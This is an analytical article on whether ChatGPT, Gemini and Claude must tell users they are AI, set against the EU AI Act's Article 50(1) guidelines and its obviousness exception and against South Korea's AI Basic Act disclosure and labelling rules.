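# Do ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Need to Tell Users They Are AI?

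## AI notices and the exception for obvious cases

Laws in the European Union, South Korea and several American states require companies to tell people when they are talking to an AI chatbot. Some of these laws make an exception where this is already obvious. ChatGPT (made by OpenAI), Gemini (Google) and Claude (Anthropic) seem to fit this exception, since their makers openly sell them as AI. But these companies also license the underlying models to other businesses, whose products often don't use the ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude name.

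Suppose a woman uses the same AI model in three places on one day. In the morning she opens the maker's own interface, the website or app that the maker runs under the assistant's name, and asks how to get red wine out of a carpet. At noon she asks about a refund through a "Chat with us" box on the website of the shop that sold her the carpet. This is an embedded assistant, an AI chat inside something that people use for another purpose. In the evening she asks the wine question again in a housekeeping app. That app is a white-labelled product, which runs on the maker's model but carries only another company's name.

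In the morning, she might know from the brand that no human is answering. She can't tell from the shop's chat box, because many shops have an employee answering through one that looks just like it. Whether she can tell with the housekeeping app depends on the name and description its seller gave it.

An AI notice is a message, label or spoken statement telling a person that they are dealing with an AI system. Such a notice would settle the matter in all three places. AI status means only that the other party in the conversation is an AI. An obviousness exception is a rule that removes the duty to give a notice where AI status is already plain.

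### Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act

The European rule has applied since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Article 50* page, providers must design AI systems "intended to interact directly with natural persons" so that those people "are informed that they are interacting with an AI system". The duty does not apply where this is "obvious from the point of view of" a person who is "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", taking account of "the circumstances and the context of use". A separate exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. Any required notice must be clear and given no later than the person's first interaction. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, did not change this wording.

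The rule covers the shop's AI only if it interacts "directly" with customers. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, an employee who uses AI to help write replies and then sends them personally falls outside the rule. If the model's own output reaches the customer, the rule applies even if a human could have stepped in, though the two arrangements may look identical to the customer.

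Article 50(1) places the duty on providers. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a provider as a person or organization that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and offers it "under its own name or trademark", whether for money or free. A deployer is one that uses an AI system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. Deployers have duties elsewhere in Article 50, such as labeling deepfakes, but none under Article 50(1).

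The maker is the provider of its own app. The company behind the housekeeping app will normally be a provider too, although it trained no model, because it had a system built and sells it under its own name. If the shop bought a finished chatbot from a software supplier and uses it unmodified, the supplier is the provider and the shop is a deployer. If the shop built the chatbot in-house and runs it under its own name, the shop is the provider, according to an example from the European Commission. The chatbot may look the same to the customer in both cases, but the provider is the company that owes her the notice.

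A different authority may also enforce the rules. According to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, national market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement. The Commission's AI Office is responsible where one company provides both the model and the system built on it, as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do in their own apps, and for systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

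### The average person test

The European Commission traces the standard of a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person to the "average consumer" of EU consumer law. The best-known early statement of that standard concerns eggs. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the two consistently. Applied to chatbots, the standard is the average person test.

A German company sold eggs in packs marked "6-Korn", or six-grain. The six cereals made up 60% of the hens' feed, and the company put a slip of paper in each pack praising their effect on the eggs. Local food officials objected. A German appeal court agreed with them, holding that the label would lead a significant proportion of buyers to think the hens ate only the six cereals. Germany's Federal Administrative Court then asked whether to judge the label by the understanding of real shoppers, which a survey could measure,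 or that of an imagined shopper whom judges construct.

In *Gut Springenheide* (1998), the Court of Justice mostly favoured judging labels by their effect on an imagined consumer. Judges must ask what the label would lead an average consumer to expect, and they should generally do this without a poll. The average consumer is reasonably well informed and reasonably careful. A court that has particular difficulty may still order a poll or an expert's report as guidance. That court then decides, under its national law, how many misled consumers are too many.

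A survey of how many Europeans recognise the name Gemini would be evidence of whether it is obvious to users that they are dealing with AI, but it would not settle the question. EU law sets no percentage of brand recognition at which the exception applies.

*Compass Banca*, which the Court of Justice decided in November 2024, was the most serious challenge to the average-consumer benchmark. An Italian lender had offered customers a personal loan together with unrelated insurance, and many believed they could not get one without the other. Italy's competition authority fined the bank €4.7 million. On appeal, the Italian Council of State asked whether the benchmark had to change in light of research on bounded rationality, the finding that people decide with limited attention and make predictable mistakes (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025, *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*). The Court kept the benchmark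 but accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions. It held that a bias counts only where someone has "duly established" that it materially distorted behaviour in the specific situation. Hinrichs and De Hert regard this as a very cautious change with a high threshold.

*Who is the average consumer?* (2024), a post on a European consumer law blog, quotes the Court's explanation of "reasonably well-informed", which is more useful for AI notices than the argument about biases. The phrase covers what any consumer can reasonably be presumed to know, given social, cultural and linguistic factors, but not information "specific to the transaction in question". Consumers may by now be presumed to know that ChatGPT is an AI chatbot. But a particular carpet shop's use of a language model in its chat window is specific to the transaction, and even a customer who follows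 technology news every day could be unaware of it.

The Court also recalled that people's attention varies with the kind of goods or services. Someone seeking a refund will probably read the replies more closely than the small print around the chat box.

The consumer cases apply only partly to chatbots, though. In *Compass Banca*, those who claimed that a practice had distorted a buyer's behaviour had to prove it. The European Commission reads Article 50(1) as requiring a provider who wants to leave out the notice to show that AI status is obvious. Doubt therefore helps a trader accused of misleading people but hurts a chatbot provider who relies on the exception. The hypothetical person also changes, because the provider has to consider an average member of its system's likely audience, who is different for a tool sold only to programmers than for a free app.

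### What the notice is for

Recital 132 of the AI Act gives the reasons for the rule. (Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law.) Its full text, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 132* page, names two dangers, "impersonation or deception". In its guidelines, the European Commission says the recital is also meant to let people make informed decisions about a system's output, avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust, which means trusting the system about as far as it deserves. The last two aims are reasonable for a transparency rule, but they are the Commission's additions, since the recital mentions neither overreliance nor trust.

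A chatbot's brand can keep users from mistaking it for a person without protecting them from other harms. Someone using ChatGPT under its own name is unlikely to think that an OpenAI employee is replying, but may still believe an invented court case or follow bad advice about a medicine. In *From Large Language Models to Long Lasting Manipulations*, a paper on advertising inside chatbots, Mooij and Puri (2025) argue that people bring questions about every part of their lives to assistants such as ChatGPT even when the assistants do not merit that trust, and that the conversational form tempts people to treat the software as human. They do not measure these effects, but the users they worry about know which product they have opened. They also ask whether the law could expect a reasonably informed and circumspect user to be suspicious of every answer, even a recipe for apple pie.

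An AI notice on a well-known assistant does little to help users calibrate their trust in its answers. The line "You are interacting with an AI system" gives a regular ChatGPT user no new information and no indication of how often the answers are wrong. A warning about mistakes would help more, but Article 50(1) requires only that people be informed that they are interacting with an AI.

The exception is just as narrow. Only AI status must be obvious, and a person can be certain of that without knowing how a language model works or when to doubt it. The wider purposes could still matter through the average person test, which the European Commission wants applied with the objectives of Article 50(1) in mind. A judge who took overreliance seriously might then be slower to call anything obvious. That would stretch the text, in which "this is obvious" refers only to the fact of interacting with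 an AI system.

### How a brand can give AI status away

The literal meaning of a product's name is the crudest signal that it is an AI, and of the three, only ChatGPT's name helps much. It contains "chat" and the initials of "generative pre-trained transformer", a type of language model, though the initials only inform people who know what they stand for. Gemini is a constellation. Claude is a French first name, and someone who saw it at the top of a chat window without any other context could reasonably expect a person.

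People can learn from advertising, news and friends that Claude is a chatbot, even though the name itself doesn't indicate it. Most brand names work this way (few people think of fruit when they see an Apple laptop). But reputation only helps people who have heard of the product. Surveys can measure their share, which may differ among the three assistants. Reputation also depends on the name being shown. If a carpet shop's chat window uses the maker's model without the maker's name, the assistant's reputation doesn't help even customers who know it well from elsewhere.

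Another signal is the user's own choice to open the product. Someone who looks up an assistant, installs it, makes an account and types a question usually expects an AI. This seems the best of the signals because it depends less on fame. People who have never heard of Claude seldom install it. If the product is paid, other law strengthens the signal. The European Commission points out that the AI functionality of a subscription chatbot may be an essential characteristic, which the trader must disclose before the consumer is bound by a contract, however obvious the AI may be later. A paying subscriber should therefore have been told at the checkout.

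Choosing to use a service can show that a user knows it is an AI, but not if somebody else made the choice, as when a parent hands over a tablet with the app already open or a colleague passes on a link. The shop's customer chooses to click on "Chat with us", but she does so to get help with a refund, which could come from a human or a machine. For the housekeeping app, the answer depends on the advertising. If the seller advertises "your AI housekeeper", installing the app shows that the buyer knows it is an AI, just as opening ChatGPT does, but a buyer who was promised "expert advice, day or night" might well expect human experts.

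### The argument for giving the notice anyway

Not everyone knows the names ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, and a notice takes only one line. The European Commission's sample wording, "You are interacting with an AI system", is seven words long, and one prominent notice before a person's first interaction will usually be enough. The Commission considers the word "assistant" alone too vague, and a sentence in the terms and conditions does not count. The maker of a branded general-purpose assistant, a chatbot for many tasks offered under its maker's product name, loses almost nothing by including a notice. It helps people who know less about these products than the average person, such as someone using a chatbot for the first time on a relative's phone.

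The usual reply is that people stop noticing labels they do not need. The European Commission warns of "banner blindness", and users who have often dismissed a notice in ChatGPT might miss the same notice in a shop's chat window, where they did not already know they were talking to an AI. This is a fair objection to a permanent banner or a reminder every ten minutes, but a much weaker one to a single line at first use. The Commission also leans towards giving notice, reserving the exception for cases with "almost no doubt left" that the other party is an AI.

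## The European Commission's guidelines on chatbots open to the public

The European Commission's guidelines of 20 July 2026 leave room for doubt about whether the obviousness exception covers any chatbot that the general public can use, even one as famous as ChatGPT, which people download and open themselves. The exception is dealt with in paragraphs 42 to 45 of the Commission's *Annex to the Communication to the Commission* (2026), document C(2026) 5054. On a strict reading of those paragraphs, OpenAI cannot rely on the exception, because anyone can open ChatGPT, including children and people who know little about AI. A looser reading would allow it if those users would also realise they are talking to an AI.

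### Picturing the average user

A provider that wants to leave out the AI notice must first decide which group of people the average user is drawn from. Under paragraph 44 of the guidelines, that group must include the people the system is meant for and anyone else reasonably likely to use it, especially where the general public has easy access. The European Commission adds that the people exposed to a system are not always its target audience. So a chatbot provider probably couldn't exclude twelve-year-olds just because its terms set a higher minimum age.

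The provider then assesses how well informed, observant and careful an average member of that audience is. It has to assume less knowledge and attention if children, elderly people or people with disabilities are likely users, and may assume more if only professionals have access. It also has to consider how familiar the audience is with digital products and AI, along with social, cultural and linguistic factors.

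ChatGPT's foreseeable audience is almost everyone with a phone. OpenAI therefore can't treat an office worker who has used the app every day for two years as the average user. The average has to reflect an audience that also includes schoolchildren and retired people who are new to the app.

Under paragraph 45, the provider asks whether this person would find it obvious that they are dealing with an AI. The European Commission lists some cues that may matter, such as a robotic or human-sounding voice, writing style, a human profile picture, and the ability to hold a highly personalised conversation. Taken alone, these cues weigh against it being obvious that ChatGPT is an AI, since it writes fluently and adapts to the user. The strongest signs that it is an AI, its name and the user's own decision to open it, are not on the list. They can still count, because Article 50(1) refers generally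 to the circumstances and context of use and the Commission does not present its list as complete.

The average person must also have "almost no doubt left". An adult who has opened ChatGPT in its own app probably meets that standard, since there is no human they might suspect of writing the answers. The imagined member of the wider audience probably does too. But the main obstacle for ChatGPT is the sentence about vulnerable users in paragraph 45.

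### What changed between May and July

The exception was easier to use in the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations*, which the Commission released for consultation in May.

| Question | Draft, May 2026 | Final text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How should a provider read the exception? | No guidance | Restrictively, because it deprives people of a clear notice |
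| How sure must the average person be? | No level of certainty beyond "obvious" | "Almost no doubt left" |
| Does it help that people know chatbots exist? | No guidance | Not by itself, because they may still fail to recognise one |
| What if vulnerable people are likely users? | The provider must assume less knowledge and attention | The same, plus a sentence that bars the exception and has two possible readings |
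| Which AI game characters qualify? | Those in any video game | Those in single-player games, if AI status is obvious to every player |

Under the May text, OpenAI could have argued that its audience includes children and older people, so it should picture a user slightly less informed than the average adult. It could then have said that no notice is due because even that user knows what ChatGPT is. OpenAI can make the same argument under the July text, but the new sentence on vulnerable users may block the conclusion that no notice is due.

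In the final text, the European Commission explains the higher standard by saying that people find it increasingly hard to tell an AI from a human. It mentions avatars, AI agents, the anonymity of online contact and the human-like way AI systems now write. These are good reasons for caution about a stranger's messages or a voice on the phone. They apply less to ChatGPT in its own app, where a user who has knowingly opened an AI already knows what is answering.

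The European Commission also changed its examples of when it is obvious that a user is dealing with AI. In May it listed coding chatbots available only to professional developers, diagnostic tools for trained health professionals, and characters in video games. In July it narrowed the video game example and added two more: an internal assistant for staff who have had proper training and know that they are using AI, and AI in a home appliance that only helps people operate the appliance.

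The May and July versions give much the same examples of systems that need a notice: lifelike robotic pets, realistic avatars in virtual reality, and chatbots in online platforms or helpdesks. In May, the helpdesk example covered replies that people may perceive as "neutral or human-generated". The July version dropped "neutral", which limits the example to whether people realise they are dealing with AI. Someone may mistake a shop's chatbot for an impartial adviser and still know that it is a machine.

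Neither version names ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or any other branded general-purpose assistant as an example, either of a system that is obviously AI or of one that needs a notice. This omission is strange, given how many people use these products. Their providers have to argue from examples that don't closely match their own products.

### Whether public access defeats the exception

The European Commission states that if "the general public or consumers" may access an AI system, and these include vulnerable persons "for whom the interaction is less obvious", then "the exception cannot be relied upon in order to protect those vulnerable users efficiently". It gives children, the elderly, people with disabilities and people with lower AI literacy as examples of vulnerable persons.

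On the strict reading, public access is enough to rule out the exception. A footnote to paragraph 34, which concerns the form of notices, supports this. It treats vulnerable people as part of the audience of any system intended for all members of the public, even if the provider does not target them. Every public app has some users who know little about AI, so no public app could qualify. The word "efficiently" also fits a rule that providers tell everyone instead of trying to identify the few who need telling. Three of the Commission's five examples of obviousness involve only professionals or trained staff.

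The other two examples are a serious problem for the strict reading. Children and grandparents use ovens and washing machines, yet the Commission accepts that AI built into a home appliance needs no notice if it only helps with the appliance. Many people who play single-player games are children, and the Commission exempts these games if it is obvious to all users, "including vulnerable persons", that they are interacting with AI. That condition would be pointless if having vulnerable users were enough to rule out the exception.

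On the looser reading, which relies on the words "for whom the interaction is less obvious", vulnerable users rule out the exception only if they are less likely to realise that they are dealing with an AI. This reading also fits better with paragraph 44, where the presence of children or elderly people lowers the knowledge that a provider may assume. There would be no reason to adjust the average for a public audience if their presence alone ruled out the exception. The rule on vulnerable users also appears in a list of factors that "may be relevant", which is an odd place for an absolute rule.

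Article 50(1) refers to the average person and does not mention vulnerable users. Recital 132 does mention them, but in connection with implementing the duty to inform, which mostly concerns how a provider gives the notice. The average person test can be met even if some people don't realise they are talking to an AI. If the least informed user of a public app could always prevent the exception from applying, the test would no longer be about an average person. However, paragraph 43 calls for an interpretation consistent with consumer law.

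The looser reading is therefore the stronger one, but ChatGPT does not clearly pass under it. Users of any age are unlikely to think that a person is answering them through the oven or the single-player game. But people do use chat apps to write to each other, so the retired man whose daughter told him to "ask it anything" might suppose, at least on the first evening, that someone at the company was typing back.

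Under paragraph 42, the provider has to "assess and demonstrate" how common such mistakes are. Showing that ChatGPT is well known among adults in general would not be enough. OpenAI would need something more like a test in which children and older first-time users open the app and say who or what they think is replying. If almost all of them said a computer or an AI, the looser reading would favour the exception. If a noticeable share of the older users said a person, OpenAI would have to give the notice even though most of its customers don't need it.

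An authority could still prefer the strict reading because it is simpler to apply and because the Commission added the bar in July along with other changes that all narrowed the exception. A provider can avoid that risk by including a one-line notice.

### What industry groups argued

Some in the industry had hoped for a much wider exception. *Transparency Obligations for All AI Systems* (Barata Mir, 2025), a paper for the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), called the exception "broad". It argued that because the rule is meant to prevent impersonation and deception, the duty to inform does not apply where the risk of deception is clearly absent.

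This is probably the best argument for a branded assistant in its own interface, since OpenAI does not present ChatGPT as a person and gains nothing if a user takes it for one. But users can be mistaken even if no one tried to mislead them. To show that the risk is clearly absent, a provider would have to show that its users know they are dealing with an AI. The obviousness exception already requires more or less the same thing, so the purpose of the rule doesn't relieve the provider of having to show it.

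Barata Mir also suggests that the output can reveal that a chatbot is AI, because a very fast and comprehensive answer "clearly points at the use of AI". A long, tidy essay that appears in two seconds is indeed hard to attribute to a person, but this clue comes too late. The law requires that users be informed by the first interaction at the latest, and a user who works it out from the speed of the reply has already sent a question, perhaps a private one. Many helpdesk chats would offer the same clue, yet the Commission still wants a notice there if people may think a human wrote the replies.

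The Association for Competitive Technology (ACT), which represents small app developers, responded in June, on the last day of the consultation. In its *Stakeholder consultation on the draft Guidelines on the transparency requirements* (2026), ACT claimed that European consumers widely understand that customer service uses conversational AI, but it offered no survey or other evidence. It asked the Commission to accept a "chat with us" or "help bot" interface as sufficient when the company pairs it with an initial AI disclosure, so users would still be notified.

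According to the final guidelines, people's general awareness that chatbots exist does not imply that they recognise one when they meet it. This answers the broader claim, whether or not the European Commission had ACT in mind. It seems right for customer service, since a person who knows that many shops use chatbots still can't be sure whether a particular shop does. It is less convincing for ChatGPT in its own app, where users have opened a specific product that they may already know is an AI.

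On 3 July four trade associations, including CCIA's European branch, sent the Commission a joint letter about the draft. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) does not contest the obviousness exception. The associations objected mainly to the rules on deepfakes, the marking of AI-generated content and the weight given to a voluntary code of practice. They warned that blanket disclosure wears out users' attention, but only when discussing labels on deepfakes. Their silence on chatbots suggests that they could accept the May version of the exception. It is not evidence of their view of the stricter July version, which had not yet been published.

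One of the signatories, BSA (the Business Software Alliance), had also sent its own response in June. In a summary, BSA (2026) asks for exemptions for certain professional uses and certain dealings between businesses. The new example of an internal assistant for trained staff partly meets this request, but it doesn't cover consumer apps.

Another complaint was that the test is hard to use. In an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons about the draft, a lawyer named Rauer welcomed the guidance but said it rests on "familiar but abstract" consumer-law concepts of limited practical value to non-specialists. The July text has more examples and a clearer threshold. But a small company without a lawyer would still have to picture an average member of its foreseeable audience and estimate how unsure that person would be that they were talking to an AI. Most such companies would do better to put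 up the notice.

### What counts as a notice

The law does not prescribe wording or design. Under paragraph 35, a notice must explicitly tell people about the "artificial, non-human nature" of whatever they are interacting with. The European Commission suggests a plain label or banner, or a greeting in which the chatbot introduces itself as an AI. For phone calls, it suggests a spoken sentence at the start, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". Icons, coloured frames and special sounds can support a notice, but a sound alone is not enough.

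The word "assistant" alone does not tell users that they are dealing with AI, because people also work as assistants. A customer who reads "Your assistant will be with you shortly" could reasonably expect a shop employee. The Commission groups the word alone with human-like representations that may mislead users. The spoken example also contains "assistant", but "AI-powered" removes the ambiguity.

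Paragraph 38 rules out several other solutions if the provider uses nothing else:

- A disclosure in the terms and conditions, a web address or the documentation is not enough, although Barata Mir had suggested that the terms of service could contain it.
- An invisible watermark does not help, because the user cannot perceive it.
- "Services on this website use AI" is too general on a site with many services, since it doesn't tell the visitor which of them involve AI.
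- "This system uses LLMs" is too technical. (LLM stands for large language model.)

The last of these implies that a brand name is not an AI notice. If a sentence about LLMs is insufficient, the letters "GPT" in a product's name are surely insufficient too, and the names Gemini and Claude are even less informative. A brand name can help a provider only through the exception, as one of the circumstances that make it obvious that the chatbot is an AI.

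The guidelines are less clear about how often a notice must appear, which ACT had asked the Commission to explain. Paragraph 40 usually accepts a single notice before first use, but paragraph 143 says the information should appear at least once at the start of an "interactive session", which could mean every new conversation. Paragraph 143 also treats each new person's first contact as a first interaction, so if a father dismisses the notice on the family tablet and then hands the tablet to his son, the son has not been informed. A short permanent label beside the text box would cover all these cases, and the Commission recommends placing disclosures near the input or output field.

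Some situations call for more than one notice. In May the European Commission wrote that periodic reminders "may be necessary" in sensitive contexts. In July it wrote that they "are likely to be necessary" in riskier contexts. Its July list of examples is longer and includes chatbots that interact with children or elderly people, conversations with users in distress, AI companions, and advice on health, law or money.

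A general-purpose assistant may do nearly everything on that list in one afternoon. Read literally, the guidelines could require regular reminders throughout ChatGPT, which would conflict with the Commission's advice to keep notices proportionate and avoid banner blindness. Deciding by conversation would be more sensible, since a reminder may help someone who has spent an hour describing their loneliness but would only annoy someone converting grams into ounces.

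The May draft only encouraged providers to ensure that a system discloses that it is an AI when a user asks. The July text requires them to design the system to do this, and also to disclose it when the conversation suggests that the user is confused. If the obviousness exception applied, this requirement would not, because both come from Article 50(1). But when a user seriously asks "Are you a person?", it suggests that AI status is not obvious to everyone, and a provider that received many such questions would find it harder to defend the exception.

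Notices must also suit their likely readers. Where children may use a system, the wording must be child-friendly and easy to understand, and people with disabilities must be able to perceive the notice. OpenAI therefore has to consider vulnerable users when it designs a notice for ChatGPT, even if their presence does not automatically oblige it to give one.

### Start date, fines and enforcement

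The duty to tell people they are interacting with AI began to apply on 2 August 2026, including to AI systems already on the market. The European Commission describes a transitional period until 2 December 2026, but it covered only the machine-readable marking of AI-generated content by older systems. OpenAI could not use it to postpone an AI notice in ChatGPT.

Large companies can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would face at most €60,000. When setting a fine, authorities should consider how serious the infringement was, how long it lasted, what consequences it had and whether the company was negligent or acted on purpose. An authority can open a case on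 its own initiative, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain, including a user who mistook a chatbot for a person.

The European Commission describes the AI Office's enforcement role as limited, but that role covers the best-known assistants because their makers provide both the model and the app. If another company uses OpenAI's model in a product it sells under its own name, a national authority will normally be responsible, unless the product is part of a very large platform or search engine designated under the EU's Digital Services Act.

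The AI Office is part of the Commission and is named on the cover of the May draft. The institution that chose to read the exception narrowly would therefore also decide whether ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude could use it. National authorities are less closely connected to the draft, but they are unlikely to ignore it. In *Part 1*, a commentary on the draft, the law firm William Fry expects them to follow the guidelines closely and to have to justify any departure.

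On 20 July the Commission approved only the content of the draft guidelines, because the translations were not ready. According to the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would become applicable only once formally adopted, although the law itself would apply from 2 August. The European Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted and offers downloads in 23 languages.

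Adopting the guidelines does not make them binding on courts. If OpenAI were fined for leaving out the notice and challenged the fine, the judges would start from the words of Article 50(1). They could accept the strict reading of paragraph 45, the looser one or neither. Only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

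## South Korea's exemption for products that are plainly AI

South Korea also does not require an AI notice for products that plainly run on AI. Its exception depends mostly on things an inspector can see, such as a product's name and the words on its screen. It does not mention the average person, on whose view the EU rule depends, so it is easier to apply to ChatGPT. It also matters less than the EU exception, because a company that must give notice can do so in its terms of use.

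South Korea's rules are in Article 31 of the AI Basic Act and Article 23 of its Enforcement Decree, which supplies the details. Both took effect on 22 January 2026. They apply to generative AI, which includes any chatbot that writes its replies with a language model, and to "high-impact" AI. CSET's *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), an English translation, defines high-impact AI as AI that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in fields such as health care, hiring and lending. Two days before the rules took effect, Kim Kyung-man, the science ministry's head of AI policy, told journalists that practically no existing AI was high-impact, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부 "AI기본법, 위험 대비 제도일 뿐…과도 규제 아냐"* (2026). So the rules normally apply to a chatbot because it is generative. A shop's bot that uses AI only to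 choose among staff-written replies would probably fall outside Article 31.

### Advance notice and output labels

Companies must tell users beforehand that a product runs on generative AI. They must also label what it produces. The table is based on a newsletter from the law firm Shin & Kim (2026) on the ministry's transparency guidelines. The penalties come from another of the firm's newsletters, *AI Basic Act Update* (2026).

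| | Advance notice, Article 31(1) | Output label, Article 31(2) |
|---|---|---|
| What users must learn | The product or service runs on generative AI | Generative AI produced this output |
| Accepted methods | Terms of use, a contract or the sign-up process; text on the screen; a sign at the place of an offline service | A mark that people can perceive, or a machine-readable mark plus at least one written or spoken notice |
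| Penalty | A fine of up to 30 million won | An order to correct the breach |

Ignoring a correction order can also lead to a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly €20,000). Article 31(3) adds a stricter rule for deepfakes, meaning sounds, images and videos that are hard to tell from real ones. Users must be able to recognise clearly that these come from AI.

The labelling duty covers chat replies as well as pictures and documents. For a chat service, the ministry accepts an opening notice, a logo that stays in the chat window, or the on-screen line "the AI model generates real-time data". If there is no room for text, it accepts a tooltip. The line about real-time data is a poor choice, since many people would not connect it with who is answering them. It is hardly clearer than the sentence about LLMs that the European Commission rejects.

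Kim said at the briefing that for output shown inside a service, it is enough to tell users that they are using an AI service. One plain line in the chat window can therefore satisfy both duties, but a sentence in the terms of use satisfies only the first, judging by the methods Shin & Kim lists. A column by the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook, 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, mentions terms, manuals and screens without separating the methods for notices from those for labels. The newsletter is the better guide because it covers each duty separately and cites the pages of the guidelines.

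A notice that appears only in the terms of use meets South Korea's advance notice duty even if nobody reads it, but the EU does not accept such a notice.

### What can make AI use obvious

The draft decree of September 2025 already contained the main features of the exception. Chambers and Partners' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* (2025), an article by the law firm Lee & Ko, gives a close English version. The duties did not apply where AI use was "evident, taking into account the product or service name", on-screen wording or markings on the outside of the product.

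In Shin & Kim's English summary of the final decree, the exception includes cases where AI use is apparent from "the product or service name or text, etc. displayed on user screens", from the product's exterior or from "the output itself". Lee & Ko's version of the draft does not mention the output. A separate exception covers AI that a company uses only for its own internal business.

An app called "AI Translator" is an easy case because users can see from its name that it uses AI. But the decree refers to generative or high-impact AI, and users can't tell from the word "AI" alone which kind a product uses. This should rarely matter for a chatbot, because anyone who knows that an AI is writing the replies effectively knows that it is generative.

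On-screen text is an odd basis for an exemption, because it is also an accepted way to give the notice. A company that writes "This service uses generative AI" above its chat box has already given the notice and doesn't need the exemption. The exemption can only help when the wording, such as "Ask our AI anything", falls a little short of a proper notice.

The phrase "the output itself" could cause more trouble. As in the EU, a fluent, instant answer comes too late to replace advance notice, and if it counted, nearly every chatbot would be exempt. Obviously AI-generated output is a much better reason to omit a label than to omit advance notice. For example, a cartoon with the words "made with AI" drawn into it doesn't need a separate label.

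Neither law firm's version mentions an average person, a required degree of certainty, or vulnerable users, who may be enough to block the exception in the EU. Users' age and their physical and social circumstances do matter for deepfake notices, as they did in the draft. South Korean law also has a category of "AI-vulnerable" people, which includes people with disabilities and those aged 65 or over. But according to Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026), a note on the decree amendments planned for July, the category concerns policymaking and help with the cost of AI services. None of the amendments it describes changes the transparency rules.

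### The ministry's guidelines

Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025) summarises the entry on exemptions in the ministry's draft guidelines in one line, which names obvious AI use and purely internal use. Shin & Kim's newsletter on the final guidelines describes disclosure methods for chat services, voice assistants, games and document tools, but gives no example of a product exempt because its use of AI is obvious.

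The newsletter names several services to explain who has duties under the Act. Its examples of AI developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and the Korean company Naver, which makes HyperCLOVA. An AI-using business offers a product based on a developer's AI, as Wrtn Technologies does with its writing service. A YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora is only a user and has no duties. These examples place OpenAI under the Act but don't settle whether ChatGPT qualifies for the exception.

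Under the advice on games, a company can label an AI character by stating in the character's name that it is an AI. This suggests that a name like "AI Shopkeeper" would count as a label, but "Claude" would not, because it doesn't include that information.

### Labels on the output of an exempt service

The obviousness exception can also remove the labelling duty. Shin & Kim summarises the exception as removing "all or part" of the notice or labelling duties, but does not say when a company is exempt from all of them and when from only some.

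Under the ministry's approach, output that leaves a service through a download or a share button must itself carry a label, even if the service's own screen already discloses the AI. This makes sense because the app's name and screen inform the person using it, but not someone who later receives the file. The most sensible reading is therefore that an exempt chatbot need not label replies that people read in the app but must still label the files it exports.

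The company can label a text file in the document header or in the metadata, information stored with the file that readers don't normally see. It can label computer code with a comment. If the company uses only a hidden mark, it must tell users at least once, when they download the file. The methods listed for text do not cover a paragraph that someone copies into an email, so the recipient may never learn that ChatGPT wrote it.

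Deepfakes need a label whatever the app is called. The Asia Business Daily's *When and How Should AI-Generated Content Be Labeled?* describes a clear label that humans can recognise as mandatory "without exception", though artistic works may display it less obtrusively. The exemption for obvious AI could hardly apply to deepfakes anyway, since they are by definition hard to tell from the real thing.

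### ChatGPT, Claude and a shop's chat window

OpenAI has a good case for the exception. "ChatGPT" is a service name, and the "G" in "GPT" stands for "generative", which is what the Act is meant to make clear to users. Not everyone knows what the initials stand for, so if the ministry considered only a name's literal meaning, OpenAI would also have to rely on the text on the screen. If the ministry considers reputation as well, the name is probably enough. The wording of the exception allows either reading.

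Claude's name does not suggest AI, so to qualify for the exemption Anthropic would have to rely on the brand's reputation, which may be weaker than ChatGPT's, or on what the screen shows. A line such as "Claude is an AI" beside the text box would make it clear, but it would be so similar to an ordinary notice that the exemption would hardly matter.

The Act covers both companies, although they are based abroad, because it applies to services offered to users in South Korea. But neither would gain much from the exemption, since one sentence in the terms of use meets the advance notice duty and one line in the chat window can meet the duty to label replies.

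The case is different for a carpet shop in Seoul that puts another company's language model behind a box marked "Chat with us", with no mention of AI. The lawyer 이 gives almost exactly this case, a shopping site's support chatbot built on an outside model, as a typical AI-using business. But on the day the Act took effect, ZDNet Korea's *규제 사정권 밖이라지만"…AI 기본법 첫날, 책임 경계에 업계 '촉각'* (2026) quoted an industry source who could not tell whether a company that used another firm's model would count as merely a user. The lawyer's reading is more convincing, because the shop offers the chatbot to its customers as a service.

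The exception does not cover this shop, because neither its name nor "Chat with us" indicates AI, and an employee could have written a polite message about a refund. The shop must therefore notify customers in advance, but it can put the notice in its terms, which few customers open before using the chat.

The labelling duty protects the customer. Under the guidelines, the chat window itself should show an opening notice, a permanent logo or another accepted sign. According to ZDNet Korea, the rules at first allowed companies to label output with metadata alone, and the government added a requirement for at least one visible or spoken notice after people raised concerns about deepfakes. Without that change, the shop could have met both duties with a sentence in its terms and a code that only software can read.

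The penalties are badly matched to the two notices. The shop risks an immediate fine if it leaves the sentence out of its terms, but it first receives an order to correct the omission if it leaves out the sign in the chat window, which customers would actually see.

### Industry comments and the grace period

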